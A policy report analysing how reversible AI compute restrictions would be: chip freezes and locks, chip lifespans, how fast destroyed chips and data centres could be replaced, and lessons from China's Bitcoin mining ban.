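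Forethought also argues that starting with a freeze keeps more options open. Governments can lift a freeze later if they need more compute. If they start by building and then discover that they can't reliably detect cheating, they have to destroy hugely valuable data centres and factories, which the owners will resist. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards freezing first for this reason.

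Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and says he would be happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, but he sees reasons to prefer more chips. Unlike data centres, which governments can destroy, algorithms can't be removed once people know them. He also expects new kinds of AI to cause more safety problems than larger numbers of familiar ones. Safer methods may also need more computing power. If one needed ten times as much, a year or two of growth under Plan A could supply it, whereas under a freeze the work would take ten times as long.

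Forethought accepts much of this. It agrees that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow, and that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. But its argument about the order of steps depends on how hard it is to give up valuable hardware, so the argument holds even if the 600-fold estimate is far too high.

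A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments wouldn't go further and dismantle the whole chip supply chain. An author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could gain a great advantage if everyone else had stopped, whereas under Plan A the open projects would stay ahead of it.

### Whether a locked chip is really gone

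A chip that has stopped for lack of a code is still intact. If the two governments settle their dispute, the rival can send the code again and the chip can run almost immediately, at almost no cost. The owner might also find a way to remove the lock. Withholding the code is therefore among the quickest and cheapest steps to reverse. However, unlike a seal, a lock inside the chip keeps working after the inspectors leave.

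How long the locks on the chips would hold against an owner trying to break them depends on where the chips are. The owner would have to work under threat of attack if the chips were in a foreign data centre within the rival's reach, whereas at home its engineers could work in private for as long as they needed. Before relying on codes alone, governments would want independent teams to test how long the locks last against an owner with physical access to the chips.

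Scher and colleagues mention related options that differ in how reversible they are. Their mutual switches would disable chips permanently, so a later agreement couldn't turn them back on, although some parts might be worth salvaging. Shared licences for new chips would give more than one government a say over whether those chips run, but a refused licence could be granted later. Hosting chips in third countries would be reversible unless someone destroyed them there.

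Licences would also leave out chips made before the rule took effect. If the world's compute stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, licensed chips would make up two-thirds of it after one year and 96 per cent after three. Under a hardware freeze, almost all chips would be old ones without the lock, so governments would have to modify them, move them within a rival's reach or destroy them.

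## How long AI chips last and how fast destroyed ones could be replaced

A hardware freeze would leave states with the chips they already own, so its effect over time depends on how quickly those chips wear out. The effect of destroying chips depends on how quickly factories can replace them. Most AI chips would work for longer than the few years that people in the industry often cite, a figure that describes how long owners want to keep them. Estimates of replacement time go out of date quickly, because chip output has more than doubled every year.

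### How often chips fail

The best-known public count comes from Meta, which published a record of 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of those stops to faulty AI chips and another 72 to their HBM. Together that makes 220 failures, which gives a yearly rate of:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an estimate of permanent losses. Meta counted interruptions, and technicians can often get a chip working again by resetting it or repairing its server. New electronics also tend to fail more in their first months than in the following years. However, the failure rate may rise again as chips age, and nobody knows how the H100 will perform in its eighth year because Nvidia only began shipping it in 2022.

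Meta also reported 11 months of data from two older research clusters, which together had about 24,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor. In one cluster, hardware and system faults took servers out of service 6.5 times per thousand server-days, or about once every five months for each eight-chip server. In the other, the rate was 2.3. If each fault had destroyed one chip, the first cluster would have lost about 30 per cent of its chips a year. But servers usually return to service after a repair or restart, so these rates are a better guide to how often a large training run will stop than to how long the chips will last.

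### Why owners retire working chips

An owner may replace a chip that still works because a newer one earns more from the same space and electricity. Company accounts give a rough idea of when owners expect this to happen, because companies depreciate servers by spreading their cost over the years they expect to use them. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft used six years for their servers and Meta used five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

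The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was a more realistic lifespan and that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming a longer one. A $30,000 chip costs its owner $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 if it lasts three. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because the hardware lasts that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still busy. Google said that some of its own AI chips were in full use after seven or eight years. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia sells the chips, so both had a financial interest in the dispute. But the old chips still in paid use are good evidence that many remain useful well beyond three years.

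Running an old chip is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips do, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt H100 running all year would use about $1,000 worth of electricity. Owners have a stronger reason to retire old chips, which is that a site may have no power to spare for better ones. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so an owner who can't get a larger grid connection gains a lot by switching.

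If an agreement stopped the production of new chips, this reason would disappear, and owners would keep the old ones until they broke. In the notes to its draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI justifies having looser rules for chips than for chipmaking equipment partly by saying that AI chips typically last only a few years. That reasonably describes today's market, but a state could use its chips for longer after leaving an agreement that had stopped production.

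### How long a frozen stock would last

If a state loses the same share w of its working chips every year and gets no new ones, the share left after t years is:

share left = (1 − w)^t

| Yearly loss | Time until half the chips are gone | Share left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 74% |
| 5% | 14 years | 60% |
| 9% | 7.3 years | 39% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 11% |

Even at Meta's annual failure rate of 9 per cent, half the stock would survive for more than seven years. China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 1.1 million in ten years, still far more than it would need for the largest training runs of 2025. Owners could slow the decline by running chips less intensively or by combining working parts from broken servers, while a shortage of spare parts would speed it up.

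Wear has had little effect on the world's total stock of AI chips so far, because most of the chips are new. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84 per cent of all those ever sold. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because it expects them to make only a small difference. It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

Chips kept switched off should last longer than chips in use, because heat and electric current cause much of the wear. Specialist suppliers store ordinary processors in sealed, dry packaging for ten years or more before selling them to makers of aircraft and other long-lived machines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) loses its data without power but is not damaged. A stored server's batteries run down, some of its capacitors deteriorate and its cooling system can corrode, but a state could replace these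 with ordinary parts.

Chips like the H100 do not yet have a long track record. Their packages are large and join several materials that expand at different rates, so damp and changes in temperature could damage them. Any plan to keep chips in cold storage for years would need to include regular tests of samples. Without evidence that storage ruins them, other governments should assume that most stored chips would still work.

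### What limits the supply of new chips

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales began.

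Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest Western designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor silicon. The rest of that silicon went into phones, computers and other products.

| Component | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
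|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor silicon | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| Advanced packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

A government in a hurry to replace destroyed AI chips could order chip factories to make AI processors instead of phone processors, but it would soon run out of the memory and packaging needed to finish them. It would do better to expand memory and packaging capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. A wafer is a silicon disc on which many chips are made at once. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. It also reports that memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025.

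Expanding production takes much longer when it requires a new factory for advanced silicon. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. Its first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took from 2022 to the end of 2024. Three to four years is therefore a fair estimate for an experienced company that can buy all the machines it needs.

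The most important of those machines are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ASML delivered between 40 and 50 a year in 2024 and 2025. That rate limits how fast the industry can add factories, but it wouldn't delay a state that had destroyed only its chips and wanted to replace them, since the factories that made them already have their machines.

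### What a replacement costs

The cost of replacing an H100-equivalent depends heavily on the buyer. An Nvidia B300 costs about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, but much of that price is Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e, the best value that Epoch AI lists, provides 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second for each dollar. (A bit-operation is one arithmetic operation multiplied by the number of bits it uses.) An H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, so matching it with TPUs costs about $4,400.

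That is the price Google pays its suppliers, and another buyer would pay more. Still, it suggests that a government could rebuild its stock for well below the market price if it made its own chip designers sell at close to cost. Replacing half of the world's end-of-2025 stock would cost $44 billion at the price of TPUs, compared with $160 billion at the price of B300s.

China would pay more for its own chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has about half the H100's computing power, so an H100-equivalent would cost about $40,000.

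The gap is smaller for whole data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The Amazon site in Indiana cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A state that had destroyed only the chips wouldn't have to pay for new buildings, although newer chips may need more power or different cooling.

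### How quickly the old stock would return

Suppose that factories now make r H100-equivalents a year and that their output has always grown at a steady rate g. If no chips ever wear out, adding up all past output gives today's stock:

stock = r ÷ g

Over the next T years, the same growth would add:

new chips = (r ÷ g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

If a state destroys a fraction f of the stock, the old level returns once the new chips equal f × r ÷ g. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives:

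T = ln(1 + f) ÷ g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, so a year of production at the current rate equals 92 per cent of the stock. If output stayed at its current level, the recovery time would be f ÷ g.

| Share of chips destroyed | Recovery if output keeps growing | Recovery if output stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 7 months |
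| 90% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 9 months | 13 months |

Figures for 2026 suggest that the formula is roughly right. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so output growing at this rate should have added about 30 million in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 1 million in its second fiscal quarter and 2 million in its third. Together that makes about 26 million, not counting TPUs from the rest of the year or any chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. If states had destroyed every AI chip at the end of 2025, they would have had more computing power by the end of 2026 than they had before.

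Even after the world's stock of chips returned to its old level, it would be smaller than it would have been without the destruction. The number of missing chips would stay the same, but it would be a shrinking share of a growing stock. Two years after total destruction, the world would have 84 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Without the destruction, it would have reached that amount only about two months earlier.

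The calculation makes several assumptions:

- the agreement doesn't restrict the factories
- buyers still have the money and the desire for new chips
- the data centres are ready to receive them
- no chips wear out, which matters little over a few months

The second assumption is the most doubtful. AI companies pay for new chips partly with income from the ones they have, and investors might hesitate to finance replacements for chips that governments had just destroyed. If output fell by half and stayed there, replacing the whole stock would take 26 months. But a government that believed it was in a race could order the chips itself.

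Counting in H100-equivalents may also make recovery look slower than it would be for some uses. In one year the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips have better memory and faster links. A state that destroyed old chips and bought the same number of H100-equivalents in new ones could therefore run more agents than before.

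### The United States and China

The world figures apply to the United States as long as it can keep buying its usual share of new chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Ten per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 is about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports a similar total for China, since it puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the country's computing power. ChinaTalk's higher figure of 2.8 million includes about a million that Chinese companies use abroad.

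Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but over a third of that depends on foreign memory from old stockpiles or smugglers. If China had destroyed the 2 million, these sources could replace them in the following times, assuming constant yearly supply:

| Source of new chips | H100-equivalents a year | Time to replace 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 2.3 years |
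| Huawei chips with Chinese memory of any kind | About 500,000 | 4 years |
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | About 120,000 | 17 years |
| Three million imported Nvidia H200s | 3 million | 8 months |

The second row assumes that the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR is Chinese, which Epoch AI considers possible but hasn't confirmed. The 17 years in the third row is too long because Chinese HBM production is growing quickly. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could match 1 per cent of Nvidia's output using only Chinese HBM. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, that 1 per cent would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Together with smaller amounts in 2026 and 2027, this would let Huawei replace the 2 million in about three years. Production by other Chinese chipmakers would shorten this somewhat.

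Processor silicon is a less serious limit for China, as for the rest of the world. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expects 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 a month. Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's, partly because SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

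If the American and Chinese governments changed their policies, imported Nvidia chips could do more for China's recovery than several years of production by Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States had licensed sales of the H200, but none had reached China when Tom's Hardware reported on them in 2026. American officials wanted Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

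Smuggling would also help replace destroyed chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes power for cooling and the rest of the servers, it corresponds to about a million H100s.

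If the United States and China each destroyed half their AI chips and the agreement then collapsed, the United States could replace its losses in five months, while China would need about 14 months at Huawei's 2026 output. This gives China a reason to insist that any deal also limit chip factories. But the United States' faster recovery depends on factories abroad. Most of its processors and packaging come from Taiwan, and much of its memory comes from South Korea. If those governments refused to supply a country that had broken the agreement, the United States would recover far more slowly. An agreement that required supplier countries to refuse would make the destruction harder for both sides to reverse.

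### Stopping or dismantling the factories

A state that halts AI chip production but keeps the factories intact can restart fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. A state with no chips left would therefore wait about four months for the first new ones and, at constant output, another 13 months to rebuild its old stock. This 17-month total assumes that the factories have kept their staff and tools, for instance by making phone processors in the meantime.

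Dismantling only the packaging lines would be a cheaper way to block AI chips, since it would spare the factories that make other advanced processors. But the industry can build such lines quickly. TSMC added packaging capacity of roughly 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, and at that pace it could rebuild all the packaging capacity it had at the end of that year in about two years. Memory makers would also keep much of what they need to produce HBM, which consists of stacked layers of ordinary memory, as long as they went on supplying computers and phones.

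A production cap is a middle course. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of caps in MIRI's draft but set no figure. The formula for wear can supply one. If factories add a share c of today's stock each year and owners lose a share w of their working chips, the stock eventually settles at:

long-run stock = c ÷ w

If 9 per cent of AI chips are lost each year, holding the stock at half its present level would require yearly production of about 4.5 per cent of today's stock. Factories now produce 92 per cent of the stock in a year, so production would have to be capped at about a twentieth of current output. Holding the stock at a tenth of its present level would require a cap of about a hundredth of current output. Such caps would shut down nearly all AI chip production, so owners would fight them hard, and even a small amount of hidden production would matter. The caps would also need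 regular revision as better designs fitted more computing power into each wafer.

MIRI would let production continue under monitoring, but its treaty notes mention a complete ban as an alternative if states can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. If states banned production without destroying any chips, wear would take more than seven years to halve the stock, again assuming the 9 per cent rate. Destroying half the chips would achieve the same reduction at the start.

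Dismantling the whole supply chain would delay the replacement of destroyed chips the longest. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy that supply chain. China's experience supports this estimate. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030, despite heavy investment and effort.

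However, China makes AI chips without EUV machines. SMIC uses older lithography machines, which need more steps and waste more silicon. A plan that removed only the newest equipment would therefore leave a state able to make hundreds of thousands of weaker AI chips a year, if it had memory for them.

The ten-year estimate also applies to a country that starts without ASML's engineers, designs and suppliers. A country that had dismantled its own plants a few years earlier would still have people who remembered how to run them. ASML has delivered roughly 300 EUV machines in total. If AI chips need 12 per cent of them, in line with their share of advanced silicon, that is 36 machines, less than ASML makes in a year. Closing the factories that serve AI companies would therefore delay AI chip production by a few years if ASML stayed in business. For a ten-year delay, states would also have to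 dismantle ASML and its main suppliers, which would eventually stop the production of advanced phone and computer chips too. No one has tested how long experienced engineers would take to restart such an industry.

### Falling requirements

Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor a every year, a state that has kept a share s of its chips can match its old capability after:

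time = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(a)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, they would offset a 90 per cent cut in computing power in 2.1 years with no new chips. If 9 per cent of the surviving chips wear out each year, this would take 2.3 years. If chip production also keeps growing at its present rate, it would take about five months, compared with eight months from new chips alone.

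The threefold rate agrees with a 2024 study by researchers from Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who found that the computing needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main improvements on small models and added others from the literature, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, so a state with few chips left might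 gain less from new algorithms than the usual estimates suggest.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in December 2025 that the computing needed to match an existing capability might be falling as much as 60-fold a year. This rate is relevant to a state leaving an agreement, since such a state would often be trying to reproduce a capability that others already had. It could, for example, train its model on the outputs of existing models. Prices also suggest fast progress. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

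| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Time to offset a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' results for small models | 5.5 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues' draft | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's upper figure for catching up | 7 months |

All these rates come from years when companies had more chips each year to test new ideas. If a shortage of chips and limits on research made the halving time twice as long, a 90 per cent cut would hold for a little over four years instead of two.

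Better algorithms can't help a state with no chips, but they make hidden chips more valuable over time. At the threefold rate, a state that had secretly kept 5 per cent of its stock could match the capability of its old stock in 2.7 years, well before it could build a new advanced chip factory.

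## How fast a closed or converted data centre could return to AI work

A state that wants to resume large-scale training needs a building with power and cooling for its chips. In the United States, transformers, backup generators and grid connections now take longer to get than AI chips, so an agreement might delay a restart by removing power equipment without touching the chips. The delay would be long if the state had to wait its turn for new equipment, but recent construction suggests that a builder in a hurry can avoid much of the wait.

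### The parts of a site

Electricity usually reaches a large site over a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear directs the current and cuts it off when there is a fault. If the main supply fails, diesel generators take over. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for 238 such generators at one site built for Anthropic. A liquid coolant carries heat from the chips to water, and chillers or cooling towers outdoors then cool the water.

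Property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts an average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, excluding computer equipment. Giga Energy, which sells electrical equipment, attributes 40 to 45 per cent of construction costs to electrical systems, 15 to 20 per cent to cooling and 13 to 14 per cent to the building shell. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that Cushman & Wakefield, another property company, puts power infrastructure at only 21 per cent. This figure may be lower because Cushman & Wakefield defines the category more narrowly.

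Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. A grid connection takes longer. JLL puts the average wait in the main data centre markets at more than four years, and Spencer and Singh (2026) say in the International Energy Agency report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that it can reach five to ten years in many places.

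POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey that found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. More recent reports give longer waits for the biggest transformers, with pv magazine (2026) reporting up to four years and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reporting three to five. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear can take 80 weeks to arrive.

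Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues report that backup generators from the leading makers can take up to 107 weeks to arrive. Their publisher's investment arm stood to gain from the story because it had invested in a rival maker that promises faster delivery. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* gives lead times of 25 to 55 weeks for major electrical and mechanical equipment, including cooling.

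| Part | Wait for a new one in the United States | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Building shell | 18 to 24 months | About $1.5 million |
| Grid connection | Over 4 years on average in the main markets | Depends on the site |
| Large transformers | About 2.5 years, up to 5 for the biggest | Part of the electrical total |
| Switchgear | 10 to 18 months | Part of the electrical total |
| Backup generators | Up to 2 years | Part of the electrical total |
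| All electrical systems | Set by the slowest item | $2.4 million to $5.1 million |
| Cooling | 6 to 13 months | $1.7 million to $2.3 million |

These costs are rough because they apply the two companies' percentages to JLL's average, but they show that the power equipment is much cheaper than the computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a site with a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computer hardware. The electrical systems would cost between $2.4 billion and $5.1 billion, or 8 to 17 per cent as much as the hardware. A government that gave up its transformers and switchgear would lose far less money than one that shredded its chips, but it might wait longer for replacements.

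However, buyers spend much of these waits queuing for a factory slot. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER magazine that there is no real shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. Tarver has a commercial interest in saying so, but a government that could move its own order to the front of the queue might get transformers about as quickly. It could also take them from other industries. Most of these figures describe the American market, and China, which exports transformers to the United States, would probably wait less.

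### The fastest recent builds

xAI, the developer of Grok 4, built its first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, inside a former Electrolux factory. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that the work took 122 days after others had told the company to expect 24 months. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) roughly agree. Satellite images show the first work on 24 April 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s were running by 2 September, 131 days later. They drew 139 megawatts with the rest of their servers, and the site had cost $5.3 billion.

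Installing the computers took little of that time. According to Lockwood, Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Preparing the building, power and cooling took most of the other hundred or so days. xAI avoided the wait for a large grid connection by bringing in portable gas generators, and added grid power later. It doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

The second site, Colossus 2, needed far more power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later, the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents and 239 megawatts of computer equipment. By June 2026, after fifteen and a half months, it had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, at a cost of $35.8 billion. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a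 shorter time of six months for the first 200 megawatts, and says that comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months.

The second site's power also came from gas turbines, which xAI placed just across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 megawatts of generation for the site and no grid power. Many of the turbines are temporary. xAI has agreed to remove them by July 2027 and is building a permanent plant with 41 turbines to replace them.

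These are lower bounds for a single site. A whole country could not restart its data centres this way at the same speed, because the supply of portable turbines to rent is limited. Spencer and Singh say that new gas turbines take around five years to arrive, and that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, about twenty times what Colossus 2 has. Even among ordinary projects, more than half of those under way in 2025 slipped by three months or more, according to Facilities Management Advisor.

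Colossus 1 lost part of its cooling in September 2025, while xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of what the site could run fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then returned to the old level in November. Removing all the cooling would stop the site, but this example suggests that a well-funded owner could restore the cooling in months.

### Whether missing power would delay a restart more than missing chips

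If every part had to come through the normal queue, large transformers would take the longest, with an average wait of two and a half years. Replacing a destroyed network would take three to twelve months, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows about half a year for buying tens of thousands of AI chips. Losing the grid connection would add further delay. If the utility had promised the site's electricity to other customers in the meantime, the government would have to take it back from them, which would be unpopular and hard to hide.

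A state could restore power to one site in four to fourteen months by using turbines, borrowing transformers or moving to the front of the queue. That range overlaps with the time needed to get a new network or new chips, so removing power equipment would add little delay.

A state that had kept its chips could also install them in a factory that already has a strong electricity connection, as xAI did with the Electrolux building. Demolishing the old data centre would do little to prevent this, because there are thousands of other large electricity users. Colossus 2 draws only about 0.2 per cent of the total American power supply, which Epoch AI puts at 500 gigawatts. AI chips and high-bandwidth memory have no comparable pool of substitutes.

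The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10^24 FLOP, which makes this problem worse. On 11 August 2024, three weeks before its first phase was complete, Colossus 1 already had 25,000 H100s and 35 megawatts of equipment. Many factories draw that much power. At 40 per cent efficiency, those chips would pass the limit in about 28 hours, but they would need about 19 months to match the training of Grok 4. A shortage of power would therefore do more to prevent very large runs than to enforce a low limit.

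Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. Such a rule would be easier to check than most, since gigawatt sites are visible from space. It would slow the growth of computing while it lasted but would leave existing sites ready for use.

### What happened to cryptocurrency mines

Governments have never closed AI data centres on a large scale, but China once closed its Bitcoin mining industry, which is similar in some ways. Miners run specialised computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The combined speed of these computers worldwide, called the hashrate, can be measured from Bitcoin's own records, so a sudden closure anywhere is visible at once.

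China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from three quarters in September 2019 to roughly two fifths by June 2021, when the government banned mining. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the world's hashrate (the computing power used for mining) fell by 38 per cent that month and that declared mining in China dropped to practically zero. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the hashrate reached its low of 57 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second on 27 June. It had recovered to 194 by 21 December, almost the level before the ban, and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

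Much of that recovery came from machines that Chinese owners had moved abroad, and some came from new machines. Between April and August 2021, the American share of world mining rose from 17 to 35 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 per cent. The added demand overloaded Kazakhstan's grid. After repeated power cuts, the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones, and the country's share fell to 13 per cent by January 2022.

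China's own share of the world's mining was back at 22 per cent by September 2021 and was still 21 per cent in January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much in a month. It thinks many had never stopped, and had hidden their locations during the summer by routing their internet traffic through other countries. They used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. The ban had shut the large, visible mines but left the owners with their machines.

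Malaysian police went further in July 2021, when they used a steamroller to crush 1,069 seized machines in the city of Miri after raids on miners who had stolen electricity. The machines, worth about $1.3 million, could never mine again. But even if all of them had been fast models for the time, they would have provided only about 0.1 exahashes per second, or 2 per cent of Malaysia's total. Rauchs puts that total at about 5.5 exahashes per second at the end of August, or 4.6 per cent of the world's mining. Illegal mining continued, and in late 2025 the Malaysian government put the value of electricity stolen since 2020 at more than $1 billion.

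Mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum is a closer parallel to conversion, because miners used graphics processors, which can do many kinds of work. In September 2022, Ethereum's developers switched to a system that needs no mining, and within a day millions of these processors were no longer needed for their main use. Some owners began mining smaller currencies, such as Ethereum Classic, whose hashrate rose several-fold. These currencies couldn't support all the miners, so other owners sold their processors to gamers or rented them out for graphics and AI. Most of the processors were poorly suited to training large models because they had little memory and slow links. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum mining company and had moved into renting out computers before the switch. It later became a large AI cloud company, mainly using new Nvidia chips.

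Bitcoin mines can be converted to AI work, but their machines have to be replaced because they can't run AI models. Galaxy, an American finance company, agreed in March 2025 to provide CoreWeave with 133 megawatts for AI at Helios, its Bitcoin mine in Texas. It borrowed $1.4 billion for the work and planned to deliver in the first half of 2026, roughly 10 to 15 months after signing. TeraWulf, which mined Bitcoin at a former coal power station in New York State, agreed in August 2025 to supply more than 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, about 16 months later. It expected to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or around $2 billion in total. These were the companies' plans, and the work may have taken longer.

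Both projects cost nearly as much per megawatt as JLL's average for a new data centre, so reusing the old mines saved little money. The mines were valuable because they already had grid connections, which might have taken four years to get at a new site. AI data centres would also keep their grid connections if an agreement converted them to another use that needs a lot of power.

An AI cluster would be harder to move than a Bitcoin mine. A Bitcoin mining machine weighs about as much as a large suitcase, draws about 3 kilowatts, runs independently of other machines, and needs only fans and a slow internet connection. An NVL72 rack draws over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and a training cluster also needs fast links between racks. Inference needs less of this infrastructure, so operators could spread inference chips across many sites more easily. Despite these difficulties, smugglers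 have moved large numbers of AI chips into China.

The miners could also move abroad, because the United States and Kazakhstan had not banned mining. Under a broad AI agreement, most countries that could host the chips would be members, and inspectors would have a register of the chips. Closing data centres without such a register would at least partly repeat China's experience. Destroying the chips would prevent their dispersal if the authorities got hold of nearly all of them, which the Malaysian police did not.

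### Estimated restart times

The following estimates are for one American site with 100 to 250 megawatts of computer equipment. They assume that:

- the government wants the site back urgently and will pay for speed
- experienced staff are available
- the building still stands
- the network is intact, or staff replace it while other work goes on
- other countries don't block the sale of chips or equipment

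| Condition of the site | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Powered off but maintained | A few days | 3 weeks |
| Powered off and neglected for years | 1 month | 3 months |
| Emptied, with the chips in storage nearby | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| Emptied, with new chips on order | 6 months | 11 months |
| Stripped of transformers and switchgear | 4 to 8 months | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Stripped, with the grid connection reassigned | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 10 years |

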